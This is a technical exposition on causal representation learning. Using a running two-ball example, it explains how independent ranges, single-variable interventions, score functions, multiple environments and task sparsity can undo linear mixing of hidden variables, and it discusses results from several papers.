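In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja and colleagues prove a theorem that uses independent ranges instead of statistical independence. It starts from a representation that is affinely equivalent to the true variables. Each true variable must be bounded and able to take all values near its bounds, and every pair must have independent ranges. The learner then looks for a linear transformation that gives every pair of learned coordinates independent ranges too. According to the theorem,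 the resulting coordinates equal the true variables up to order, scale and shift.

In the two-ball example, the matrix L turns the square into a parallelogram with corners at (3, 2), (1, 0), (−3, −2) and (−1, 0). ẑ₁ ranges from −3 to 3 and ẑ₂ from −2 to 2, but the parallelogram fills only a sixth of the rectangle given by these ranges. For example, the corner (−3, 2) is missing because ẑ₁ = −3 requires both balls to be at −1, while ẑ₂ = 2 requires both to be at 1.

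The general proof extends this argument:

1. Rescale every true variable to range from −1 to 1. Suppose that two learned coordinates both contain z₁ with a positive weight.
2. One coordinate can be close to its minimum only if z₁ is close to −1. The other can be close to its maximum only if z₁ is close to 1.
3. Both extremes occur, but never together, so the two coordinates do not have independent ranges. If the weights have opposite signs, the same argument works with two minima.
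4. Learned coordinates with independent ranges therefore cannot share a variable. There are as many coordinates as variables, and each coordinate contains at least one variable, so each contains exactly one.

Step 3 is incomplete when there are more than two variables. A learned coordinate reaches its extreme only if all the variables mixed into it reach theirs at the same time, and independent ranges for every pair do not guarantee this.

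The theorem is false as stated for three variables. A counterexample is three variables whose range is the convex solid with corners at (1, 1, 1), (−1, −1, −1) and the six orderings of (1, −1, 0). Every pair of variables fills a whole square, but rotating the solid by 60 degrees about the line through (1, 1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) leaves it unchanged, and each new coordinate combines all three variables. The proof does work if all the variables together can take every combination of their values.

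### Measuring and testing independent ranges

Ahuja and colleagues turn the condition into a training objective using the Hausdorff distance. For two learned coordinates, they compare the pairs of values that occur with all the pairs that could be formed from the two separate ranges. The Hausdorff distance is the largest distance from any possible pair to the nearest pair that occurs. In the example, it is about 2.8, the distance from the missing corner (−3, 2) to the parallelogram's corner at (−1, 0), and it falls to zero after correct unmixing.

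The learner adjusts a matrix Γ to minimise the sum of these distances over all pairs of coordinates. A second matrix has to recover ẑ from Γẑ, which discourages Γ from losing information. But this does not fix the scale, because shrinking every coordinate reduces the distances without undoing any of the mixing, and the second matrix can reverse the shrinking.

Ahuja and colleagues tested the objective on their synthetic polynomial data, without interventions. In one case, they generated the variables in dependent pairs with a correlation of −0.6 but independent ranges. The table gives the lowest and highest average MCC across four settings (6 or 10 variables, with polynomial degree 2 or 3), or across eight such settings for the causal models.

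| Hidden variables | MCC before unmixing | MCC after unmixing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 0.568–0.751 | 0.907–0.994 |
| Dependent, with independent ranges | 0.627–0.712 | 0.853–0.968 |
| Independent, Gaussian mixture | 0.572–0.705 | 0.583–0.679 |
| Causal models, sparse or dense | 0.620–0.829 | 0.588–0.726 |

The second row is the most important because it shows that the method can separate dependent variables. In the first two rows, scores were lower with 10 variables than with 6, but R² was at least 0.99 throughout, so most of that loss must have come from the second step. With a neural network decoder, the method still scored 0.91 to 0.99 for uniform variables and 0.82 to 0.95 for the dependent pairs.

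The method failed for the Gaussian mixtures and the causal models, and it lowered the MCC in five of the eight causal settings. The causal models had Gaussian noise, so their variables were unbounded. Every combination of values was possible both before and after mixing, so the ranges contained no information about L. Ordinary ICA would have suited the Gaussian mixtures better because those variables were independent and non-Gaussian.

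Limiting the noise would not make the method work on causal models. If u₁ and u₂ are uniform and z₂ = z₁ + u₂, ball 2 always lands within a fixed distance of ball 1. The positions (z₁, z₂) fill a slanted parallelogram, while the noise terms (u₁, u₂) fill a square. A search for independent ranges therefore returns the noise terms, as ICA does.

Recovering the positions requires that ball 1's position not rule out any position of ball 2, though it may make some less likely. Ahuja and colleagues' pictures with causal links do not meet this condition. In these pictures, ball 2 lands either in one quarter of the box or in the diagonally opposite one, so its horizontal and vertical positions cannot take all combinations.

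Even when the condition holds, the method depends on rare observations. If ball 2 nearly always lands close to ball 1, a finite dataset may contain no picture from some corners of the square. A single faulty measurement can also extend a range and change the distance.

### Variables with a hidden common cause

ICA can also be extended to variables that are dependent only because something unobserved affects them all. Suppose tilting the box by an unknown amount s moves both balls, so that z₁ = s + u₁ and z₂ = 2s + u₂. The positions are dependent overall, but independent for any given tilt.

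In *Conditional Independent Component Analysis for Estimating Causal Structure with Latent Variables*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) look for an invertible matrix that makes the coordinates independent given a small number of common causes. They prove that, for a given set of common causes, this matrix is unique up to order and scale. The proof assumes that at most one noise term is Gaussian and that the noise terms do not all have the same variance.

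The learner does not observe the common causes, so it cannot test this conditional independence directly. Xia and colleagues instead use a consequence for the covariances. With one common cause and four coordinates, the covariance of any two coordinates is a product of one number for each coordinate, times the variance of the common cause. Therefore

cov(1, 3) · cov(2, 4) = cov(1, 4) · cov(2, 3),

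and the same holds for the other ways of pairing the coordinates. With p common causes, the corresponding determinants of size p + 1 must be zero, which requires at least 2p + 2 coordinates.

These equations alone do not determine the right matrix. Whitening also satisfies them, with or without a further rotation, because it makes every covariance between coordinates zero. Xia and colleagues choose the sparsest solution, which is reasonable if their measured variables have few causal links. But for a learned representation, L is usually arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the correct unmixing matrix to be sparse.

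Direct causal links also remain a problem. If ball 1 also influences ball 2, so that z₂ = z₁ + 2s + u₂, the conditionally independent components are z₁ = s + u₁ and z₂ − z₁ = 2s + u₂. Conditional ICA therefore again returns the gap between the balls instead of the position of ball 2.

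## Undoing the mixing with interventions on one variable at a time

An experiment on one of the balls can distinguish ball 2's position from the gap between the balls, which one dataset alone cannot do. Suppose the learner has an ordinary dataset and several others, each collected while someone intervened on a single variable, and the first step has produced the same linear mixture ẑ = Lz in all of them. The kind of intervention determines how far the second step can undo the mixture.

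### Holding one variable still

If an experimenter fixes ball 2 at position 3, the mixed representation becomes

ẑ₁ = 2z₁ + 3
ẑ₂ = z₁ + 3.

Both coordinates still vary with ball 1, but ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂ always equals −3. The learner can discover this without knowing L, by searching for weights γ that make γ·ẑ constant in this dataset. Only multiples of (1, −2) work. In the ordinary data, the same weights give ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂ = −z₂, which is ball 2's position up to scale. From a second dataset, with ball 1 fixed, the learner gets the weights (1, −1), which recover z₁. The two weight vectors are the rows of an unmixing matrix B.

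In *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, Ahuja and colleagues prove that this works for any number of variables:

1. After the first step, γ·ẑ is a weighted sum of the true variables plus a constant.
2. In the dataset that fixes zᵢ, both γ·ẑ and zᵢ are constant, so the weighted sum of the other variables must be constant too.
3. The other variables can still move in every direction. Their weighted sum can stay constant only if all their weights are zero, so γ·ẑ depends on zᵢ alone.

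Step 3 requires the other variables to fill out a region of d − 1 dimensions while zᵢ is fixed. If a third ball sticks to ball 2 whenever the experimenter holds ball 2 still, both positions are constant in that dataset, and the search could return either one or any mixture of the two.

Zero weights also make γ·ẑ constant. The theorem excludes them because all the pictures must be reconstructed from the full set of coordinates, and a constant coordinate would lose information. In their experiments, Ahuja and colleagues instead fit γ·ẑ to an arbitrary fixed target. With a target of 1, zero weights leave an error, and the best fit in the example is γ = (−1/3, 2/3), which returns z₂/3. The fit fails if γ·ẑ equals zero in the dataset, as it would here with ball 2 fixed at 0, because no rescaling can then reach the target. Fixing the length of γ would avoid this.

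The method does not require knowing which variable the experimenter fixed, or at what value. The theorem allows any distribution and any causal relations, even loops. It requires only that one variable be constant, so ordinary images that share a background colour would serve as well as an experiment. Each dataset also works independently of the others, so the method can recover ball 2 even if nobody ever intervenes on ball 1.

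Ahuja and colleagues tested the method on their synthetic polynomial data, with one do-intervention per variable. The table gives the range of average MCC over the four combinations of dimension and degree.

| Hidden variables | MCC before unmixing | MCC after unmixing |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform | 0.60–0.73 | 1.00 |
| Sparse causal | 0.67–0.74 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Dense causal | 0.70–0.80 | 0.95–1.00 |

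The search for independent ranges had failed on the causal models.

### When the first step has not produced a linear mixture

For pictures of the balls, where the mixing function is not polynomial, Ahuja and colleagues replaced the unmixing matrix with a neural network. One do-intervention per variable is then no longer enough. Consider the learned coordinate

z₂ + (z₂ − 3)z₁².

This coordinate equals 3 whenever ball 2 is at 3, and together with z₁ it forms an invertible representation, but everywhere else it depends on both balls. A matrix could not produce such a coordinate. Fixing ball 2 at other values as well would rule it out. Ahuja and colleagues prove that, with enough different values and some regularity conditions, the learner recovers the variable approximately, up to an invertible distortion.

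| Do-interventions per variable | MCC on images |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33–0.43 |
| 3 | 0.65–0.74 |
| 5 | 0.77–0.88 |
| 7 | 0.82–0.88 |
| 9 | 0.81–0.88 |

Five interventions on each of the four coordinates already require 20 datasets, and further interventions add little. Some of the remaining shortfall may come from the score itself, because the theorem allows each variable to be distorted nonlinearly, and this lowers the MCC.

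### Changing a variable's distribution

Few experiments can hold a variable exactly constant. For example, a drug may lower a gene's activity but leave that activity varying from cell to cell. In that case, no combination of the learned coordinates is constant, so the learner has to compare datasets.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, compare inverse covariance matrices. For a linear causal model, the inverse covariance matrix Θ has a simple structure, which is easiest to see by writing out zᵀΘz. For the two balls,

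zᵀΘz = z₁² + (z₂ − z₁)².

Each causal equation contributes one square, which is its squared noise term divided by the noise variance. An intervention on one variable changes one equation and therefore only one square. In the learned coordinates, the squares are (ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)² and (−2ẑ₁ + 3ẑ₂)², but the learner has access only to their sum, 5ẑ₁² − 14ẑ₁ẑ₂ + 10ẑ₂².

Suppose an experimenter scatters ball 1 more widely, so that the variance of u₁ rises from 1 to 4. The first square is then divided by 4, and the sum becomes 4.25ẑ₁² − 12.5ẑ₁ẑ₂ + 9.25ẑ₂². Subtracting the old sum from the new one leaves −0.75(ẑ₁ − ẑ₂)². This is a multiple of a single square, so the difference between the two inverse covariance matrices has rank one, and we can read off the combination ẑ₁ − ẑ₂ = z₁ from it.

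Interventions on ball 2 are less straightforward, because ball 2 has a cause:

| New equation for ball 2 | Change in zᵀΘz | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| z₂ = z₁ + 2u₂ (only the noise changes) | −0.75(z₂ − z₁)² | 1 |
| z₂ = 0.5z₁ + u₂ (soft) | z₁(z₂ − 0.75z₁) | 2 |
| z₂ = v, with variance 1 (hard) | z₁(2z₂ − z₁) | 2 |

In the first row, the learner finds the gap z₂ − z₁ instead of ball 2's position. The rank is one, as it would be if the intervention had targeted a variable without causes. Together with the dataset in which ball 1 is scattered, this suggests two independent variables, z₁ and the gap, an explanation that fits the data perfectly.

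The soft intervention in the second row has rank two, which shows that its target has a cause, but it does not determine z₂. Let z₂′ = z₂ + cz₁ for some number c. In the ordinary data, z₂′ = (1 + c)z₁ + u₂, and under the intervention, z₂′ = (0.5 + c)z₁ + u₂. This change is also a soft intervention on the second variable and produces the same data, so ball 2's position remains mixed with its cause.

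A hard intervention removes this ambiguity because it makes the two balls uncorrelated. In that dataset, the covariance of z₂ + cz₁ with z₁ is c, so the two are uncorrelated only if c is zero. The learner, who already has z₁ = ẑ₁ − ẑ₂, finds that z₁ has a covariance of 2 with ẑ₁ and 1 with ẑ₂. The combination uncorrelated with z₁ is therefore ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂, or −z₂, the same one found with the do-intervention.

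The learner has to know that the intervention was hard. A learner that mistook the soft intervention in the second row for a hard one would choose c = −0.5 and return z₂ − 0.5z₁, and it could not detect the mistake from these datasets.

### Working through a larger causal graph

Squires and colleagues extend the argument to any number of variables by working from causes to effects:

1. Find a dataset whose inverse covariance matrix differs from the ordinary one by a matrix of rank one. Its target has no causes, and the difference reveals that variable.
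2. Remove the directions already found from the remaining differences. Choose a dataset for which only one direction is left. All the causes of its target are among the variables already found.
3. Repeat until every dataset has contributed a direction. The earlier directions that each difference involves show which variables are its target's ancestors, meaning its causes, their causes, and so on.
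4. If the interventions are hard, write each inverse covariance matrix as CᵀC with a triangular matrix C. Each intervention changes a single row of C, and the new row gives the target without its ancestors.

The method assumes a linear causal model, linear mixing, a dataset without interventions and at least one intervention on every variable. Soft interventions must change something besides the noise. Unlike ICA, the method allows Gaussian noise, because it uses only covariances. The learner does not need to know which variable each intervention targeted or which dataset has no interventions. With hard interventions, Squires and colleagues recover the causal graph and the variables up to order and scale, but with soft ones they recover only which variables are ancestors of which.

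They also prove that one missing intervention can prevent recovery. If the experimenter intervenes only on ball 1, a model with z₁ and the gap z₂ − z₁ as independent variables fits both datasets. If the experimenter intervenes only on ball 2, the rank of two reveals the causal link, but preliminary computations suggested that the variables remain undetermined. A do-intervention on ball 2 would have recovered ball 2 by itself.

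*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) shows that the same number of hard interventions is sufficient when there are more hidden variables than measurements. Covariances do not contain enough information in that case, so the proof uses higher-order statistics related to kurtosis, which are zero for Gaussian noise. The two-step strategy does not need this extension, because a successful first step already supplies one coordinate per hidden variable.

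Squires and colleagues tested their method on 500 random models with five hidden and ten observed variables. Its errors shrank as the sample grew from 2,500 to 250,000. They then fitted it to data from 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene. Because nobody knows the true variables in those cells, they simulated data from the fitted model and tried to recover that model. They succeeded, but used one million to 100 million samples because the causal effects were weaker than in the random models.

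The method requires each intervention to alter only one mechanism, which is an obstacle to using it in biology. Squires and colleagues do not expect all drug-like molecules to be this selective, and suggest choosing those that are.

### Nonlinear mixing with a linear causal model

Interventions can also achieve the first step, recovery up to linear mixing. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (Buchholz, Rajendran et al., 2023) allows any one-to-one, differentiable mixing function, subject to some technical conditions, but requires a linear causal model with Gaussian noise.

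They compare how likely each observation is with and without an intervention. As in time-contrastive learning, the effect of the mixing function cancels in the ratio of the two densities. For the hard intervention on ball 2 in the table above, the logarithm of the ratio is

½(z₂ − z₁)² − ½z₂².

This is a quadratic function of the hidden variables, however nonlinear the mixing function is. Its matrix has rank one or two, as in the linear case, apart from terms that arise when the intervention shifts the mean. Buchholz and colleagues work from causes to effects to prove that any two models of this form that match all the datasets have linearly equivalent hidden variables. The argument of Squires and colleagues then completes the second step, with the same guarantees as in the linear case. Hard interventions identify the hidden variables up to order and scale, while soft ones identify only the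 ancestral relations.

The proof needs at least one intervention on every variable. Buchholz and colleagues show that with d − 2 interventions even the first step can fail. If every intervention changes only the noise, the data are compatible with any causal graph. They also have to exclude do-interventions, although these are the easiest kind to use once the mixture is linear. A do-intervention confines the data to a slice of the range, so elsewhere there is no density to compare with the ordinary one. The proof still needs some assumption about the noise, because the result is false for arbitrary noise distributions.

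The algorithm trains a network to distinguish observations made under each intervention from those made without intervention. The last layer has the quadratic form above, so the network has to do both steps at once. A penalty discourages loops in the learned causal graph. The table compares the algorithm's MCC with that of an ordinary variational autoencoder, with one hard intervention per variable.

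| Data | Contrastive method | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 5 variables | 0.97–0.99 | 0.48–0.59 |
| Synthetic, 10 variables | 0.93–0.98 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Images of 2 balls | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| Images of 5 balls | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Images of 10 balls | 0.89 | 0.22 |

For two balls, the contrastive method's 0.87 is far above the 0.33 to 0.43 that Ahuja and colleagues obtained with one do-intervention per variable. The comparison slightly favors the contrastive method, which could rely on a nearly correct model of how the positions arose.

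All the interventions in the table also shifted the target's mean. The theorem does not need these shifts, but without them training often got stuck. On linearly mixed data with no shifts, the contrastive method's MCC was 0.05. A version with a linear encoder scored 0.90 on the same data, and the method of Squires and colleagues scored 0.83. The contrastive method therefore failed because of optimisation. The theorem does not rule this out, because its guarantee applies only to the best possible fit.

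### Nonlinear causal relations

If the causal equations are nonlinear, the inverse covariance matrix no longer describes the whole model. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the score function, the gradient of the log density. The log density is a sum with one term per causal equation, just as zᵀΘz was a sum of squares. An intervention on zᵢ changes only one term, so it can alter the score only in the coordinates of zᵢ and its direct causes.

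When the experimenter scatters ball 1, the change in the log density depends on z₁ alone. Moving ball 2 by itself therefore has no effect on it. In the learned coordinates, moving ball 2 by itself means raising ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ equally, so the difference in scores is zero along the direction (1, 1). A learner who does not know L can search for this direction:

1. Estimate the score in every dataset and subtract the ordinary score.
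2. Find a direction along which all the differences but one are zero. The remaining dataset must come from an intervention on a variable that has no effects.
3. Set that dataset aside and repeat, working back from effects to causes.
4. If the interventions are hard, subtract from each variable whatever makes it correlate with its ancestors in its own dataset.

The last step is the calculation that gave ẑ₁ − 2ẑ₂ above. Varici and colleagues prove the following guarantees for linear mixing with one intervention per variable.

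| Interventions | Causal model | Each variable remains mixed with |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | Any | its ancestors |
| Soft | Sufficiently nonlinear | only some of its direct causes |
| Hard | Any | nothing |

The learner recovers the whole causal graph in the last two cases and the ancestral relations in the first. Even where "any" model is allowed, its density must be smooth and positive everywhere, which excludes balls confined to a box. The intervention must also change the score differently for the target and for each of its causes. Hard interventions satisfy this condition whenever the noise is added to a function of the causes. In a linear Gaussian model, an intervention that leaves the weight of any cause unchanged fails the condition, so changing only the noise is again not enough.

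Nonlinearity helps because it makes each intervention more informative. In a linear Gaussian model, the difference in scores involves at most two independent directions, however many causes the target has. If the target has five causes and depends on them in a sufficiently nonlinear way, the difference can involve six directions, and the learner can test each possible cause separately.

The earlier paper *Identifiability Guarantees for Causal Disentanglement from Soft Interventions* (2023) combined polynomial mixing with soft interventions. Varici and colleagues describe its result as recovering the ancestral relations if the causal model is nonlinear in a suitable sense, and the full graph if the graph also has no loops when the directions of its arrows are ignored. The graph of the two balls has no such loops, but replacing z₂ with z₂ + cz₁ still turns one soft intervention into another,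 so knowing the full graph is not enough to separate the variables.

For arbitrary nonlinear mixing, the method of Varici and colleagues requires two different hard interventions on every variable. Between two such datasets with the same target, the score changes only in the target's coordinate. The method uses this to recover each variable up to a nonlinear distortion, without first producing a linear mixture. The learner doesn't need to know which datasets share a target.

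### The ambiguity that soft interventions leave

More soft interventions can reduce the mixing but cannot always remove it. Jin and Syrgkanis (2023) show in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* that a variable can remain mixed with a direct cause that surrounds it, meaning that the cause also directly influences everything the variable directly influences. Any effect of the variable could then equally be an effect of that cause.

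Suppose ball 2 pushes a third ball, so that z₃ = z₂ + u₃. Replacing z₂ with z₂′ = z₂ + cz₁ gives

z₃ = z₂′ − cz₁ + u₃,

which requires a new arrow from ball 1 to ball 3. With enough different environments, the learner can determine the causal graph and reject this alternative, so ball 2 is recovered. If ball 1 also pushed ball 3 directly, the arrow would exist already, and ball 2 would stay mixed with ball 1. A variable with no effects is always mixed with its causes, as ball 2 is in the two-ball example.

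Jin and Syrgkanis find this surprising at first sight, because a soft intervention can come arbitrarily close to a hard one. In the two-ball example, if an intervention reduces the weight of ball 1 to 0.001, a learner who treats it as hard returns z₂ − 0.001z₁, which is nearly perfect. But this learner has assumed, without evidence from the data, that the remaining influence is small.

To reach this limit in linear causal models, the weights in each variable's equation must vary across environments in as many independent ways as the variable has direct causes. d environments are enough if each one changes all the equations, but the number needed can grow like d² if each changes only one. Jin and Syrgkanis also prove that the same ambiguity is the best possible result for general nonlinear models with soft interventions on single variables.

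### Finding the causal order from several environments

Jin and Syrgkanis' algorithm for the linear case builds on ICA. In the ordinary data, ICA returns z₁ and z₂ − z₁. Under the soft intervention z₂ = 0.5z₁ + u₂, it returns z₁ and z₂ − 0.5z₁. Subtracting one version of the second component from the other leaves a multiple of z₁, the cause. Each run of ICA returns its components in an arbitrary order, so the learner has to match them between environments. Jin and Syrgkanis match them by their distributions, which requires each noise term to have a different distribution and to keep it in every environment.

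Chen, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Linear Causal Representation Learning by Topological Ordering, Pruning, and Disentanglement*, consider this unrealistic. Different laboratories may have different measurement noise, while the noise terms within one laboratory may well resemble one another. Their algorithm, CREATOR, avoids the matching by finding the causal order first:

1. Run ICA in every environment and collect all the components as candidates.
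2. Choose a candidate that is independent of what remains of the data after regressing on it, in every environment. This must be a variable without causes. In the example, z₁ passes. The gap z₂ − z₁ passes in the ordinary data but fails under the intervention, where it depends on both noise terms.
3. Remove the influence of the chosen variable and repeat. The order of discovery is a possible causal order.
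4. Test each possible arrow by checking whether it is needed to explain how the causal weights vary between environments.
5. Use the resulting graph to separate each variable from all the others except those that surround it.

CREATOR needs at least d sufficiently different environments and at most one Gaussian noise term in each. Under these weaker assumptions, it reaches the same limit as the earlier algorithm. In simulations with two to seven variables and 1,000 samples per environment, it recovered both the graph and the variables more accurately than the earlier algorithm, even when the noise satisfied that algorithm's requirements. When Chen and colleagues made the causal influences very weak, CREATOR often got the order wrong.

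Chen and colleagues also applied CREATOR and the earlier algorithm to the last hidden states of six language models processing news reports, fairy tales and plain texts. They expected each story's background to influence its condition and ending, and the condition to influence the ending. CREATOR found 15 of the 18 expected arrows across the six models, and the earlier algorithm found 8. However, they expected an arrow between every pair of variables, so a method that always drew all three arrows would have scored 18. The expected graph also came from common sense rather than experiments on the models, and they present the study only as a proof of concept.

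### Separating groups of variables

Sometimes the data can separate groups of variables but not the variables within each group. One way to separate groups uses the variables' ranges. Suppose ball 1 normally restricts where ball 2 can land, and an intervention weakens ball 1's influence enough that ball 2 can land anywhere in the box. The intervention is soft, but the two balls have independent ranges in the resulting dataset.

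For such cases, Ahuja and colleagues search for a learned coordinate whose range is independent of the ranges of m other coordinates. According to their theorem, this coordinate depends on at most d − m true variables, and the m other coordinates depend on none of those variables. If m = d − 1, it depends on a single true variable. But the theorem's independence condition applies to the ranges only in pairs, so the three-variable counterexample to their theorem for ordinary data applies here too.

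Another way is to use variables whose distribution is the same in every dataset. In *Multi-Domain Causal Representation Learning via Weak Distributional Invariances*, Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang (2023) divide the variables into these stable ones and the remaining unstable ones. After an affine first step, they search for learned coordinates whose distributions don't change between datasets.

If the datasets differ only in the noise of ball 2, any combination az₁ + bz₂ has variance

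(a + b)² + b² · var(u₂),

which stays constant only if b = 0. The search therefore finds ball 1. Changing only the noise of ball 2 was no help in recovering ball 2, but it is enough to separate ball 1 from it.

This works only if every effect of an unstable variable also counts as unstable. Suppose the datasets differ only in the noise of ball 1. The positions of both balls then vary across datasets, but the gap between them does not, so the search would return the gap as a stable variable. Ahuja, Mansouri and Wang therefore assume that interventions reach every unstable variable, including the effects of other unstable ones. The recovered stable coordinates contain no unstable variables but can still mix several stable ones.

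A weaker version requires only that the smallest and largest values of each stable variable stay the same. It does not assume a fixed causal graph, so it could apply to images in which sometimes a cat chases a dog and sometimes the dog chases the cat. But the learner needs many more datasets, and the ranges of the unstable variables must differ enough from one dataset to another.

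## Undoing the mixing with sparsity across prediction tasks

A learner without data from interventions can still undo the mixing if it has many prediction tasks that each depend on only a few hidden variables. The tasks have to differ in which variables they use, but the learner does not need a list of which task uses which. The variables can influence one another in any way.

The method works because linear mixing turns sparse vectors, which have many zero entries, into denser ones. Suppose the only difference between two pictures is that ball 1 is one unit further right in the second. The change in z is (1, 0), but the change in the mixed representation ẑ = Lz is (2, 1). If only ball 2 moves by one unit, the change is (0, 1) in z and (1, 1) in ẑ. Given only ẑ, we can therefore search for an unmixing matrix B that makes the changes in Bẑ as sparse as possible.

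This search can also distinguish ball 2's position from the gap between the balls, which ICA cannot do. When only ball 1 moves, the gap changes too, so both entries of (z₁, z₂ − z₁) change.

### Why mixing makes vectors denser

Lachapelle and colleagues rely on a general fact about random vectors. Let v be a random vector with d entries whose active set, the set of its nonzero entries, varies from one draw to the next. For example, v could be the change between two pictures, the weights in a prediction task, or the hidden variables themselves if each observation shows only some of them. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) study this last case in *A Sparsity Principle for Partially Observable Causal Representation Learning*.

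Multiply v by any invertible matrix M. On average, Mv has at least as many nonzero entries as v, and if the two averages are equal, M only reorders and rescales the entries. This requires two assumptions:

- The active-set condition: for every variable j, the observed active sets that leave out j together cover all the other variables.
- No exact cancellation: within each active set, a weighted sum of the active entries has probability zero of being exactly zero, unless all the weights are zero.

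The proof matches each row of M with one entry of v:

1. The determinant of M is a sum over all permutations σ of the products M₁,σ(1) · M₂,σ(2) ⋯ M_d,σ(d), each with a plus or minus sign. Since M is invertible, the sum is not zero, so at least one product is not zero. For that permutation, the entry of M in row i and column σ(i) is nonzero for every i.
2. Entry i of Mv is a weighted sum of the entries of v, and v_σ(i) has a nonzero weight in it. Whenever v_σ(i) is nonzero, entry i of Mv is nonzero too, because exact cancellation has probability zero.
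3. Entry i of Mv is therefore active at least as often as v_σ(i). Adding this up over all rows shows that Mv has at least as many nonzero entries as v on average.
4. Now suppose the averages are equal. Entry i of Mv can then be active only when v_σ(i) is. If row i also had a nonzero weight for another variable k, entry i would be active whenever v_k was. But by the active-set condition, some active set contains k and leaves out σ(i), which is a contradiction.
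5. Each row of M therefore has a single nonzero entry, so M = DP.

### Applying the result to task weights

Once a learner predicts perfectly in enough different tasks, its representation is ẑ = Lz, a linear mixing of the true variables z. If task t has weights W_t on the true variables, its weights on ẑ are W_t L⁻¹. For example, if the label is ball 2's position, the weights (0, 1) become (−1, 2).

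Mixing the variables therefore mixes the weights as well. If the learner's weights are as sparse on average as the true ones, the result above implies that L⁻¹ only reorders and rescales, and so does L. When a task involves predicting several numbers, a variable belongs to the active set if it affects any of them.

### Which tasks satisfy the active-set condition

The condition is equivalent to requiring that, for any two variables, each is active in some task where the other is not. With three variables, tasks with the active sets {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} satisfy it, because the set that leaves out any one variable contains the other two. The condition can therefore hold even if every task uses more than one variable.

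Tasks with the active sets {1}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3} fail to separate variables 2 and 3, because the two always appear together. The only set that leaves out variable 2 is {1}, which does not cover variable 3. A learner could return z₁, z₂ + z₃ and z₂ − z₃ without needing more weights than with the true variables.

The condition also fails if one variable never appears without another, even when the reverse can happen. Suppose some tasks use only ball 1 and the rest use both balls. In the tasks with both balls, the label can be written in two ways:

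w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ = (w₁ + w₂)z₁ + w₂(z₂ − z₁).

A predictor needs two weights whether it uses ball 2's position or the gap, so sparsity cannot distinguish them. Tasks that depend only on ball 2 would distinguish them, because a predictor that uses the gap would need two weights instead of one. Yao and colleagues describe the ideal case as one in which each variable is shared by its own subset of the tasks. For an arbitrary matrix L, none of these subsets may contain another, which is a stronger condition than requiring them to differ.

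Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that without the active-set condition, some groups of variables would stay mixed while the rest separate. Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien (2022), in *Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity*, proved a similar result for variables with sparse causal links over time. Step 4 of the multi-task proof already shows that two variables can mix only if one of them never appears without the other.

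If each task uses each variable independently with probability p, the chance that T tasks fail the condition is at most

d(d − 1)(1 − p(1 − p))ᵀ.

With six variables that each appear in half of the tasks, this falls below 1 per cent after 30 tasks. With 100 variables that each appear in 5 per cent of the tasks, fewer than 300 tasks are enough. But if two variables always appear together, such as an object's horizontal and vertical position, more tasks of the same kind do not help.

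### When weights cancel

Lachapelle and colleagues show why the assumption about cancellation is necessary with three tasks, whose weights are always exactly (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The active sets satisfy the condition, but a certain mixture of all three variables also needs only two weights per task. For the same tasks, a simpler mixture does even better than the truth:

ẑ = (z₁ + z₂, z₁ + z₃, z₂ + z₃).

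Each label is now a single coordinate, so the learner needs one weight per task instead of two. It would identify these sums as the real variables.

The problem disappears if the weights vary continuously. If the tasks with active set {1, 2} have labels w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ with many different ratios of w₁ to w₂, no single coordinate can match all the labels. The assumption holds whenever the weights within each active set have a density, as Gaussian weights do if none is an exact combination of the others. It fails if a particular list of weights has positive probability, or if the weights always lie on one line.

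Tasks designed by people may well have such fixed weights. If the target is the gap between the balls in many tasks and the position of ball 2 in only a few, then z₁ and the gap give sparser predictors than the two positions.

### The two-level optimisation

The main theorem of Lachapelle and colleagues combines two optimisation problems, one inside the other:

- The inner problem takes the encoder as given. For each task, it finds the linear predictor with the lowest loss among those that use no more coordinates than the true predictor uses variables.
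- The outer problem adjusts the encoder to minimise the average loss of these predictors over all tasks.

With unlimited data and infinitely many tasks, every encoder that solves the outer problem recovers the variables up to order and scale. The theorem requires continuous encoders, the active-set condition, no exact cancellation, and the three assumptions behind linear equivalence.

The true variables solve the outer problem because they allow a perfect fit with the permitted number of coordinates. Any other solution must also fit perfectly, so it is linearly equivalent to the true variables. Its predictors must also be at least as sparse as the true ones. The result on random vectors then implies that only the order and scale remain unknown. A variant of the theorem reaches the same conclusion by limiting only the average number of coordinates over all tasks.

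The proof has two distinct steps, but during training the encoder learns to represent the variables and separate them at the same time.

The theorem covers only predictors that are linear in the true variables. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) applies the same permutation argument to tasks that depend on the variables nonlinearly. It shows that a sparsity constraint can separate the variables a task uses from the rest, but the variables the task uses may remain mixed with each other.

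### Replacing the count with a penalty

A learner cannot solve the inner problem as stated, because the number of variables each task uses is unknown and finding the best predictor with a limited number of coordinates means searching through a huge number of combinations. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore replace the limit with a penalty on the weights. For tasks with a single numerical label, the penalty is the sum of the absolute weights, which makes the inner problem a Lasso regression. For tasks with several outputs, the penalty is the sum of the lengths of the weight vectors, one per coordinate, so a coordinate tends to drop out of all the outputs at once.

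Changing the encoder also changes the best predictor for each task, so the gradient of the outer loss must include this effect. Lachapelle and colleagues compute this effect by implicit differentiation, which uses only the solution of the inner problem, not the steps used to find it.

Unlike a count, the penalty depends on scale. If the encoder doubles every coordinate and the predictors halve every weight, the predictions stay the same but the penalty halves. Rescaling could therefore make the penalty arbitrarily small without separating the variables. To prevent this, Lachapelle and colleagues apply batch normalisation to the encoder's output, which gives every coordinate mean zero and variance one within each batch. Without normalisation, the representation grew without limit, training became unstable, and the predictors had few zeros.

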